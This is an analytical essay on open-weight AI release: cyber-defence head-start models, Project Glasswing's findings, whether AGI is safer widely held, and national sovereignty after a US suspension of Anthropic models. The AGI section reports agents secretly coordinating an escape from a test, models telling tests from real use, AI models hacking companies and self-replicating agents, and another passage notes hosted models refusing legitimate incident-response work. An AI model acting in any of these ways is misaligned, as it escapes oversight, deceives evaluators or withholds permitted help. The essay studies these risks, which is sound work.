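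### Commey's groups, policies and rates

Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to get a similar model elsewhere. Opportunistic adversaries don't go to that trouble, but their number grows as access gets cheaper and easier. Defenders are the many separate people and organisations that maintain software or run networks, often with little money.

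The developer has four options. It can keep the weights and control who uses the model, which Commey calls controlled access. It can give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later (a defender-first window). Or it can publish the weights immediately, with either default safeguards or minimal restrictions.

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders find an adequate substitute for the withheld model at different rates, λ. Commey's baseline is 0.95 a year for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders. The average wait is 1/λ, or about 13 months for the adversaries and 17 for the defenders. A group's rate is the sum of the rates for each route to a substitute. If theft had a rate of 0.2, distillation 0.3 and a rival's open release 0.45, the total would be 0.95. In this account, poorer defenders are slower because they cannot use many of these routes.

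### How much release adds for each group

If an adversary finds substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, it has about a 0.26% chance of finding one on any given day, however long it has already been looking. Its chance of finding none in a year is 0.9974^365, or about 39%. In general, the chance of having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the yearly rate and e is about 2.718.

Let q be how useful the model is to a group that has it. Without a release, the probability that the group has found a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), so its expected capability is q × (1 − e^(−λt)). With a release, everyone has the model, so the group's capability is q. The release therefore adds q × e^(−λt).

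If the model is equally useful to both groups and q is 1, a release adds about 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability after one year and about 0.50 to the defenders'. Defenders gain more because fewer of them would have found a substitute anyway. Withholding the model still delays sophisticated adversaries, since 39% of them would have nothing comparable after a year, but it delays defenders more.

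In Commey's baseline, the model is somewhat more useful to adversaries (1.10) than to defenders (0.95), so a release helps adversaries more for roughly the first seven months and defenders more after that. Seven months is a long time in cyber security, where open models trail closed ones by about four to seven months.

The order can also reverse. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, so after a year a release adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders. Biology might fit this example if vaccine researchers can easily get approved access to closed models while terrorists have few substitutes.

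An account with a closed developer doesn't always give a defender effective access. After its breach, Hugging Face needed to analyse records containing real attack commands, and hosted models refused to help. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead, which also kept the evidence in-house. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how long it takes to get an exemption. Remedies short of open release include giving incident responders a private copy of a model in advance or providing an emergency mode with strict logging.

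### Why the ranking can still go either way

Opportunistic adversaries change the sum the most because their rate of finding substitutes is close to zero, so a release adds nearly the full value of q to each of them. Whether release is worthwhile depends on each group's gain, weighted by the harm it causes or prevents.

Suppose that one unit of capability lets defenders prevent 10 units of harm and lets sophisticated adversaries cause 8, and that opportunists as a group would cause 1 unit of harm with the released model and none without it. After a year, release prevents about 5.0 units of harm (0.50 × 10) and causes about 4.1 (0.39 × 8, plus 1), so it prevents more than it causes. If opportunists would cause 2 units instead, the harm caused rises to about 5.1 and release is slightly worse than withholding. Even in the first case, release would be worse if being unable to recall the model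 caused a permanent loss of more than 0.9 units.

The figures of 10 and 8 depend on the balance of attack and defence. If a given amount of AI helps attackers more than defenders, the figure set at 8 could easily be larger than the one set at 10.

Commey's full calculation includes these effects along with the ordinary benefits of access, such as privacy and competition. It gives less weight to later years and assigns each policy a single score, where higher is better. Commey then recalculated the scores for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, and again with wider ranges for each input.

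| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations where it scored best | Same, with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access does much better when the ranges are wide. The best option in the baseline is a window of 1.72 years, but Commey allowed at most two years and warns against reading the length as a recommendation.

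The amount of opportunistic misuse matters more to the case for controlled access than the speed of sophisticated adversaries. Controlled access scored best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell only from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of adversary speeds to 12.9% in the fastest. A government deciding whether to restrict a model should therefore spend at least as much effort on estimating how many amateurs might misuse it as on estimating what foreign spies can already do.

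The good score of open weights with safeguards depends on Commey's baseline assumption that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse because amateurs won't bother to remove them. This looks optimistic, since amateurs can soon find copies online with the safeguards already removed. In the baseline, each percentage point of lost deterrence lowers the score by about 0.018. If safeguards deterred less than about 42% of opportunistic misuse, immediate release with safeguards would score below controlled access.

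Once a hostile state already has an adequate model, withholding another takes nothing away from that state. Withholding can then only reduce opportunistic misuse and permanent loss, and it is justified only if those gains outweigh what defenders lose by not having the model.

One also cannot infer the best policy for society from what developers choose. Commey points out that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue even if it does not improve security. When a company releases weights to win users or undercut a rival, other people bear the harm from misuse.

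### The race inside a defender-first window

A defender-first window gives selected defenders access to the model before others. This helps only if they use it to put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute or the weights become public.

Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish and τ the length of the window in years. The chance that defenders finish before adversaries find a substitute, with no deadline, is μ/(μ+λ). The chance that at least one of these two things happens within the window is 1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ). Because the rates are constant, knowing when the first event happened gives no information about which of the two it was, so the chances can simply be multiplied:

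P = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

Suppose λ is 0.95 and defenders take three months on average, so that μ is 4 a year, the top of the main range Commey tested. A two-week window then succeeds about 14% of the time and a six-month window about 74%. The other columns set μ to Commey's baseline of 2.5 a year and to a much slower 0.5.

| Window | μ = 4 (three months on average) | μ = 2.5 (about five months) | μ = 0.5 (two years) |
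|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 14% | 9% | 2% |
| 140 days | 69% | 53% | 15% |
| Six months | 74% | 60% | 18% |
| No end date | 81% | 72% | 34% |

Lengthening the window helps a lot at first and then very little. With μ at 4, extending it from six months to indefinitely adds only seven percentage points to the defenders' chance of success, because by six months either the defenders have finished or the adversaries have a substitute. Slow defenders fail most of the time however long the developer waits, so the developer would do better to help them work faster.

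### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu planned to delay the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. During the delay, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and promised to widen the group later. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying weights. According to noze, the weights came out on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule. That shortened the window to 11 days, and a window of that length succeeds about 11% of the time when μ is 4.

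*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and paid API access as available at launch, before the weights were released. Attackers could therefore use the model during that period too, though only with Zhipu's filters and monitoring in place.

Eleven days could still have been enough for some purposes. Writing a fix for one known flaw can take a couple of weeks, a much faster rate than four fixes a year. Zhipu described the delay as time to test and strengthen its own safeguards, which is a different aim from giving defenders worldwide time to patch. The delay was worthwhile as a final check before an irreversible step, but it was too short a head start to protect many people, especially since installing a fix everywhere usually takes longer than writing it.

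### Project Glasswing as a longer head start

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Claude Mythos Preview would go to a group of launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to use them first.

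Strictly, this was controlled access, because Anthropic had no plan to publish the weights. The head start ended when a competitor released its own model. If GLM-5.3 counts as an adequate substitute, the head start lasted 140 days, from 7 April to 25 August. In the table, the head start's chance of success ranges from 15% to 69%, depending on how fast defenders worked.

They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May, according to the first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the limit was now how fast people could check, report and fix them. Of 530 serious flaws it had reported to open-source projects, maintainers had fixed 75, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The report gives an average of two weeks to fix a serious flaw, which leaves out the slow cases if it covers only flaws already fixed.

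By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) showed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them and knew of fixes for 629, or 12% of those reported. If the average report had been waiting three months, that would imply a μ of about 0.5 a year, the slowest column in the table. This rough estimate is probably too low, because Anthropic misses some fixes and some of the 3,225 reports it sent without independent checks may not describe real flaws. But a published fix protects nobody until users install it, and the dashboard doesn't track installation.

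VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The security company counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger. That was 15 more than in September, while total findings had grown by nearly 12,000. Anthropic discloses each finding in the ledger in stages, which may partly explain why the ledger shows fewer fixes than the dashboard. VulnCheck also found that findings marked as duplicates had risen from two to more than 1,600 in two months. It takes this as a sign that others find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, which would mean that Anthropic's partners were not far ahead of everyone else.

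VulnCheck adds that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, and treats this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The number could also be low because defenders used their head start to fix the flaws before attackers could exploit them.

These counts cover only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that when partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix flaws in their own products, nothing appears in the ledger. The partners probably did better than the volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, which took over 100 developers about two months, according to pancake (2026) in *Myths in R2Land*. Two months corresponds to a μ of about 6. Companies using a weaker, generally available Claude model on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which suggests that having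 staff who can change the code matters at least as much as having the best model.

A developer known as pancake maintains radare2, a free tool for analysing programs, alone and as a hobby. After signing up for Anthropic's free scanning service in October, pancake received 372 reports at once, and none that pancake tested was a false alarm. The project's rules call for fixing known flaws within 24 hours. Other maintainers have found the reports less useful. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity.

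A maintainer with 372 unfixed flaws is short of time, which counts against the view that restriction mainly hurts small defenders. Downloading the weights of a model that finds more flaws would not help the maintainer much, though a model that also wrote reliable fixes might. If human labour is the bottleneck, a release adds less to defenders' real capability than the 0.50 in Commey's baseline. Attackers have bottlenecks too, so the 0.39 for them may also be too high.

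Commey recommends tying a window to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date. That makes sense for a developer that controls when the window ends, but Anthropic did not have that control because it could not stop Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3. Anthropic could pay for more people to check and fix flaws, and on these figures that would probably have protected more users than scanning more code.

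### What the formulas leave out

Commey chose the rates to illustrate the argument and did not measure them. The measured lag between closed and open models cannot replace them, because it compares release dates and does not directly show when a particular criminal group got a working substitute or a hospital installed a fix.

The assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently is least plausible for open models. When Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, both groups could download the same substitute on the same day. If both rely mainly on open releases, restriction delays them by about the same amount, and the difference between 0.39 and 0.50 mostly disappears. The groups would then differ in how quickly they can put the model to use. Commey tested such delays and found that immediate release with safeguards beats a defender-first window only when defenders are faster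 than attackers.

Constant rates are also unrealistic. Other developers may have no comparable model in the month after a breakthrough, but several may have one six months later. In that case, a short, early window is safer than the formula suggests, and a long one is riskier.

Commey also treats a substitute as either adequate or not, but real substitutes are often adequate for only part of the job. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was clearly worse at exploiting them, so it arguably ended the head start only for finding flaws. The formulas also leave out leaks from the selected defenders and the help that published patches give to attackers who study them.

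Developers could collect some of the missing numbers. Anthropic's dashboard already lists when the company reported many of the flaws, and partners could add when they shipped each fix and how many users had installed it. Commey argues that without such records nobody can tell whether a head start protected anyone or merely gave a few organisations early access.

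## Whether an AGI is safer in many hands or few

The misuse cases so far involve people using a model as a tool. An AGI could also shift power between citizens, companies and states, and it might pursue aims that nobody gave it. People who want to release such a system openly may accept that it would be dangerous, but they argue that it would be more dangerous in the hands of a few.

### The argument from the balance of power

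Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay for Meta argues at length that superintelligence should be in many hands. People's values conflict, he reasons, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others, and no technical advance could make it benevolent to everyone. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better advice. Likewise, one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had that skill, people would use it to secure their systems.

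As a case for publishing an AGI's weights, the argument has three premises:

1. Concentrated control of AGI is a greater danger than wide access to it.
2. Publishing the weights spreads power widely enough to create a balance.
3. That balance restrains people who would abuse AGI, and also the AI systems themselves.

### Whether concentrated control is the greater danger

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, gives an example in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026). A dissident who uses a closed model to plan a protest leaves a record on a company's servers, and the government can demand it. She avoids this by running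 a model on her own laptop.

AGI would raise the stakes. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), attributes historical balances of power partly to this dependence. An AI that could do all those jobs would remove it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that a state with sole control of superintelligence might build an "unshakable totalitarian regime". (Wang is the founder of Scale AI, whom Meta hired three months after the paper came out.)

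The online essay nevertheless defends concentration. It argues that someone with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear and would probably behave better as a result. It puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10%. That is a guess about how people would behave in a position nobody has ever held, and even 1% is a lot if the outcome is permanent tyranny.

The danger of a monopoly is therefore the best-supported part of the case for release. But avoiding a monopoly doesn't require giving everyone the weights, since having several competing companies that answer to courts would also avoid one.

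### Whether published weights spread power

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Publishing a model's weights equalises access to the capability but not to the chips. Suppose ten chips can run one AGI that does the work of one skilled employee. A company with a million chips then has the equivalent of 100,000 skilled employees, while a firm with 100 chips has the equivalent of ten, although both run the same model. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a reply to their paper, compares the amount of inference a country can run in such an economy to the size of its workforce today.

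Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, distinguish four meanings of democratising AI: letting more people develop it, use it, profit from it, or decide how society governs it. They find that publishing weights helps most with development and least with governance. For example, one company decides for everyone whether to publish a model. Publishing can also strengthen the original developer, which can add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire people who already know its tools. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future supports open AI for its protective value but says that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems Meta had designed.

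Zuckerberg's argument about crime relies on unequal computing power. Police and armies will have more of it than criminals, he writes, so they will get more intelligence out of the same models, and sometimes they will have better models. He also wants leading developers to give the US government copies of new models while they are still in training. This may well keep criminals in check, but it would give the government the same advantage over dissidents. Courts and elections might still restrain it, as they restrain well-armed police forces today. In that case, the balance would come mostly from those institutions and less from the published weights.

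Defenders of open release can reply that people don't always need equal power. Gladstein's dissident needs one private assistant, and a defendant may need only one excellent lawyer. Wide access should work best where a modest amount of intelligence is enough, and less well in wars and financial markets, where the side with more computing power can keep gaining from it.

### Whether defenders can stop every attacker

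Hendrycks and colleagues propose that everyone should have a technology that can both help and harm if it favours defence, but that access should stay restricted if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI that can engineer pathogens or attack power grids in the restricted group, because cures take time and old industrial systems can go unpatched for years. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would move software into the group that favours defence, but he has no comparable expectation for biology.

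The number of people with access matters a great deal when one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that each user of a released AGI has a one-in-100-million chance per year of carrying out such an attack. The yearly risk would be about 1% with a million users and over 99.99% with a billion. If five companies held the system instead, and each had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the risk would be about 4.9%, so release would be safer with fewer than about five million users. But if better defences stopped 999 of every 1,000 attacks that would otherwise succeed, the risk with a billion users would fall to about 1%. The case for release therefore depends heavily on how good defences can get.

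The threat of retaliation deters only attackers who have something to lose and expect to be caught. Hendrycks and colleagues note that AI may make attacks harder to trace.

Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful biological compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control physical materials and speed up the approval of treatments, and would change course if examples of harm emerged. However, attacks may also have been rare because few people had the skill, which an AGI would supply. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had ample motive but limited expertise, whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Changing course after the first examples would also be too late if the first were a pandemic, as Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* argues. The article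 discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

### Whether AI systems would check one another

An AGI that pursued its own aims would not be part of any balance of power among people. Zuckerberg's answer is to have many AI agents, each loyal to a different person or business, and several developers whose models have different values. The agents would compete and check one another as people do in an economy. *Resilience via fragmented power* similarly argues that a misaligned AI, one whose aims conflict with what people want, is a problem only if it can exercise substantial power.

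Putting AGI in many hands is safer only if the agents don't share the same flaw. A billion agents running on one popular model are more like copies of one employee than a billion different people. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that different AGIs would end up misaligned for the same reason. Barak agreed that this was a big and underestimated factor, though he thought carefully chosen training data could make the systems' values differ. He also thought people could keep heavily outmatched unaligned systems at bay, but did not claim that this was guaranteed.

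There is some evidence that agents from the same developer will cooperate against their overseers. According to Platformer, OpenAI's agents set up secret message boards in 2026 to coordinate their escape from a test environment, and recreated the boards after OpenAI deleted them. This is only one case, and agents from rival developers might have behaved differently.

Zuckerberg also expects mass use to show that alignment has worked, because people won't give sensitive tasks to agents they don't trust. But people can also come to trust a system that behaves well only while doing so serves its goals. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in tests has become weaker evidence of what a model will do later. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that finding and fixing faults through use, which makes ordinary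 products safer, is unsuitable for AI systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, doubts that Meta "or anyone" could control a system far smarter and faster than people. Chan and Ortutay report that he cited at least three recent cases of AI models, including one of Meta's, hacking other companies. His doubt also applies to closed developers, and he wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. If nobody can control such a system, keeping its weights private would not make it safe, though someone might still be able to switch it off.

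### Losing control after release

A developer can shut down a misbehaving closed AGI by stopping its servers, provided the system hasn't already copied itself elsewhere. After an open release, the developer can stop only its own copies. US lawmakers introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 that would require companies to be able to shut down misbehaving models, which no developer could do for weights on other people's machines.

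Some people would also modify the system. Hendrycks and colleagues describe ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone instructed to cause harm but that achieved nothing. They worry that a much more capable agent with no safeguards, told to "survive and spread", could steal cryptocurrency, pay for servers and copy itself to data centres around the world. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems could be a serious threat even with roughly human abilities.

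People could use a released AGI to build a stronger one. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if together they sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control of such a process if they ran it at full speed.

Few organisations could run an openly released AGI at scale. A model the size of Muse Spark Open needs about 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights, so 10,000 separate copies would need about 110,000 chips. The same work would take fewer chips in practice, because one copy can work on many tasks at once, but still far more than a hobbyist could obtain. Release would matter most for cloud companies and governments that already have the chips but lack a good enough model.

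Zuckerberg takes this danger seriously. He writes that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It would then need just under 1% of the world's computing power to match everyone else combined. He proposes that developers and cloud companies build a great deal of computing power and devote most of it to people's own goals. But if the 100-fold gain were real, even devoting 99% of the world's computing power to those goals might not be enough to keep the balance. Open release would also let organisations outside any such agreement start the self-improvement themselves.

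Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous scenario is one where leading developers train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because this could lead to a single superintelligence that no other system could check. This is a good reason to want several developers with systems of similar strength, but a weaker reason to publish weights, since a company can release one model's weights while running a better model in private.

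### What outside researchers have done with open weights

Seger and colleagues point out that different kinds of safety research need different kinds of access. Researchers can often measure a model's abilities by sending it questions. They usually need to fine-tune it to study how training changes its values. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, needs nearly full access to the weights. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought that interpretability methods were still too immature for the largest models, so opening those models would have added little.

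Open weights have since allowed outsiders to do some valuable safety testing. The 2026 TamperBench study, which showed how easily further training removes refusals, could not have run the same set of attacks on models available only through a company's interface. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it didn't have to rely on Zhipu's account of the model's safeguards.

These results matter most for judging open models and their misuse, and are much less informative about whether people could control an AGI. Most of the TamperBench models were small, so this kind of research doesn't always need frontier weights.

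Research on loss of control may especially need access to the most capable models, because some dangerous behaviour might appear only in them. Seger and colleagues make a similar point about abilities that emerge only at large scale, but add that outside researchers often lack the hardware to run such models. Outside study would therefore be most valuable for an AGI, which would also be the riskiest model to release.

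### Arrangements between open and closed

Three intermediate arrangements would give up some of the benefits of release in exchange for more control.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | Who can shut the system down | Effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for vetted researchers | The developer and perhaps some researchers | The developer, unless a copy leaks | Small, since outsiders can inspect but not decide |
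| Shared international ownership | A joint body | The joint body | Large for member states, small for individuals |
| Release one generation behind | The developer, then everyone | Nobody after release | Moderate, since the developer stays ahead |

Seger and colleagues suggest letting approved researchers download a model after background checks, with a unique fingerprint in each copy so that the developer can trace a leak. Alternatively, a developer could keep the weights and build an interface that lets researchers examine the model's internals. The interface is safer for an AGI, because a single leaked download would amount to an open release, as happened when Meta's first LLaMA leaked. Either way, a developer might favour friendly researchers or limit what they can study, so Seger and colleagues propose that an independent body decide who gets access. Hendrycks and colleagues would give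 vetted virologists access to abilities that other customers don't get, and withdraw that access from anyone who misused it.

**Shared ownership.** Several countries could build and own an AGI together, much as European states jointly run the physics laboratory CERN. This would address the fear that one country or company would rule alone, and Seger and colleagues think an international project could fund a lot of safety research. But the project could also spread dangerous knowledge among its members. Hendrycks and colleagues class a "CERN for AI" as a kind of monopoly and note that policymakers have shown little interest in it. They expect rival powers to sabotage any national project that aims at superintelligence. A joint project that included both the United States and China would give rivals less reason for sabotage, but it would require a treaty that neither country is close to signing.

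**Delayed release.** A developer could publish each model only when its successor was ready. If progress were fast, the older model would be much weaker than the newest ones by the time it was public, which is Barak's condition for containing unaligned systems. But a model that can design a pandemic virus can still do so after a newer system is ten times better. A delay helps with such a danger only if people use the time to build defences. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore prefer a limit based on ability, and propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

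AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes restrictions of this kind without confident evidence for them. It would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if its risk were unacceptable and no milder measure would reduce it. That standard is sensible for harms that society can observe and then correct, but for an AGI the evidence might appear only after the release could no longer be undone. A developer could gather some of it beforehand by offering the system as a hosted service and letting outsiders test it while someone could still switch it off.

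## What open weights change for countries that depend on foreign AI

A country whose hospitals and banks rely on a closed American model can keep using it only as long as the developer sells the service and the US government allows it. Neither can take away a model that the country has already downloaded, which is why many politicians outside the United States and China now treat open release as a matter of national independence. How much open release helps them depends on what they mean by staying relevant in AI, which can refer to at least five abilities.

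| Ability | What it takes | What published weights provide at once |
|---|---|---|
| Use a capable model | A model and a machine that can run it | The model, which nobody can withdraw |
| Adapt it to local languages, laws and needs | Weights, data and skilled staff | The freedom to change the model |
| Serve it to a whole country | Data centres, electricity and engineers | A free choice of who runs it |
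| Advance the frontier | Researchers and enormous computing power | A starting point that rivals also get |
| Influence the rules | Expertise, allies and something to bargain with | Very little directly |

Open release provides the first two abilities almost immediately, though only on a small scale. A hospital with a suitable server can run the model the same day, and a university can start fine-tuning it. Serving millions of people takes data centres, and a country that rents them from an American company still needs American permission. Open weights help with the rules only indirectly. For example, Japan's AI Safety Institute could test GLM-5.3 without asking Zhipu, and a government that understands a model can negotiate better over it.

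A country's access to a capability is secure only if the country would keep that capability after a foreign supplier refused to help. In June 2026, several American allies learned that their access to the best closed models did not meet that standard.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most capable models, launched days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online.

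The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak for Fable 5 that consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company replied that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same work without a jailbreak. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration says Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks and Anthropic had not taken them seriously. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a report in The Times that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. If they were right, the case is more worrying for third countries, because a mistaken order cut them off as completely as a justified one would have.

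On 13 June, the day after the order, Zhipu let subscribers to its coding service use GLM-5.2 on the company's servers, and on 16 June, four days after the order, it published the weights under the MIT licence, as Willison explains in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). SemiAnalysis also dates the model's download page on Hugging Face to 16 June. Some accounts give the first date as the release date, and others the second.

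Zhipu cannot have built the model in response, but it may have timed the release deliberately. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* notes that companies rarely launch models on a Saturday and suggests that Zhipu wanted to take advantage of researchers' irritation with Anthropic over hidden restrictions in Fable 5. Zhipu advertised the licence as having "no regional limits".

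GLM-5.2 only partly replaced what foreign customers had lost. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports a test of business documents in which Fable 5 scored 1,587 Elo points, the older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. By the usual Elo formula, Fable 5 would beat GLM-5.2 in about 86% of comparisons and Opus 4.8 would beat it in about 63%. Opus 4.8 was still on sale abroad, so a foreign company that only wanted the best model available would have chosen it. GLM-5.2 was more valuable as insurance, in case a later order covered every American model.

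The US government eased its controls in stages. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, 18 days after the order, he lifted the controls but kept the power to reimpose them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models.

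### How allied governments and companies reacted

Foreign institutions had felt shut out even before the order. Fortune (2026) reported that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had eventually received Mythos through Project Glasswing, but many others had not. ORF Middle East, a think tank, says the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to expand the programme from about 50 organisations to 120. In May a Singaporean minister told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not assume it would always get new models early.

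After 12 June the complaints became much louder. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes politicians in four European countries. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The European Commission was more restrained, asking that emergency measures "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

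The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) were meeting in France that week. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, partly to strengthen their cyber defences (Arab News, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*). President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

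In India, the suspension led to proposals for a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year and to calls to use open and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The head of Upstage, a South Korean AI company, said the episode showed that countries need models they control. The Next Web's *Anthropic curbs make the case for sovereign AI, Upstage chief says* points out that Upstage builds such models and would profit if South Korea agreed. The consultancy Gartner advised companies to design their systems so they can replace one model with another.

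Many Europeans called the order a "kill switch". IAPP's article rejects the term and treats the episode as a security problem that needed better governance. That view is partly supported by the facts, since Americans also lost access to the models and the government reversed itself in under three weeks. But a foreign hospital couldn't have known on 12 June how long the order would last, and it had nobody in Washington to appeal to.

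Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doesn't believe Europe can build models like Mythos. He would rather secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. Contracts would help if a developer wanted to raise prices or drop a customer, but they offer less protection against a government order, which a company has to obey whatever it has promised abroad. A trusted-partner scheme has the same weakness if one government can remove partners. Data centres in Europe wouldn't solve the problem either if the model they run is a closed American service, as the French AI and Digital Council notes in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). An open model on a domestic server would have kept running in all of these cases.

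### The Tony Blair Institute's case for open models

Four months before the suspension, the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) had argued that most countries should stop trying to compete at the frontier. It was written for middle powers, meaning states with a strong technology sector that cannot match the leading American and Chinese developers. The argument has three main premises:

1. Most of the value of AI comes from applying models throughout an economy, and much less from training them.
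2. A frontier model that a government built from scratch would cost billions, fall behind within months and still depend on foreign chips and cloud services.
3. Open models, software and data let a country apply AI on its own terms.

The Institute concludes that governments should fund people and organisations that can adapt any good model. It calls this goal "sovereign capability", which roughly matches the first three abilities in the table, and it gives up on the fourth.

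It recommends a national programme for adapting open models, steady funding for the volunteers who maintain widely used software, and high-quality public data in a few important fields. It also recommends that governments buy systems built on open standards and develop shared tests, which the Institute sees as the way to influence the rules. If ten health ministries adopted the same test for medical AI assistants, a developer that wanted to sell to any of them would have to pass it, but one ministry acting alone could not demand as much.

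The Institute acknowledges that downloading models does not make a country independent, and it describes two ways a country can remain dependent. Vertical lock-in happens when a model comes with a particular company's chips and cloud. Huawei, for instance, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa. Horizontal lock-in happens when a country's applications are built so closely around one family of models that switching becomes expensive. For both, the Institute recommends that countries help build the surrounding software and standards instead of only using them.

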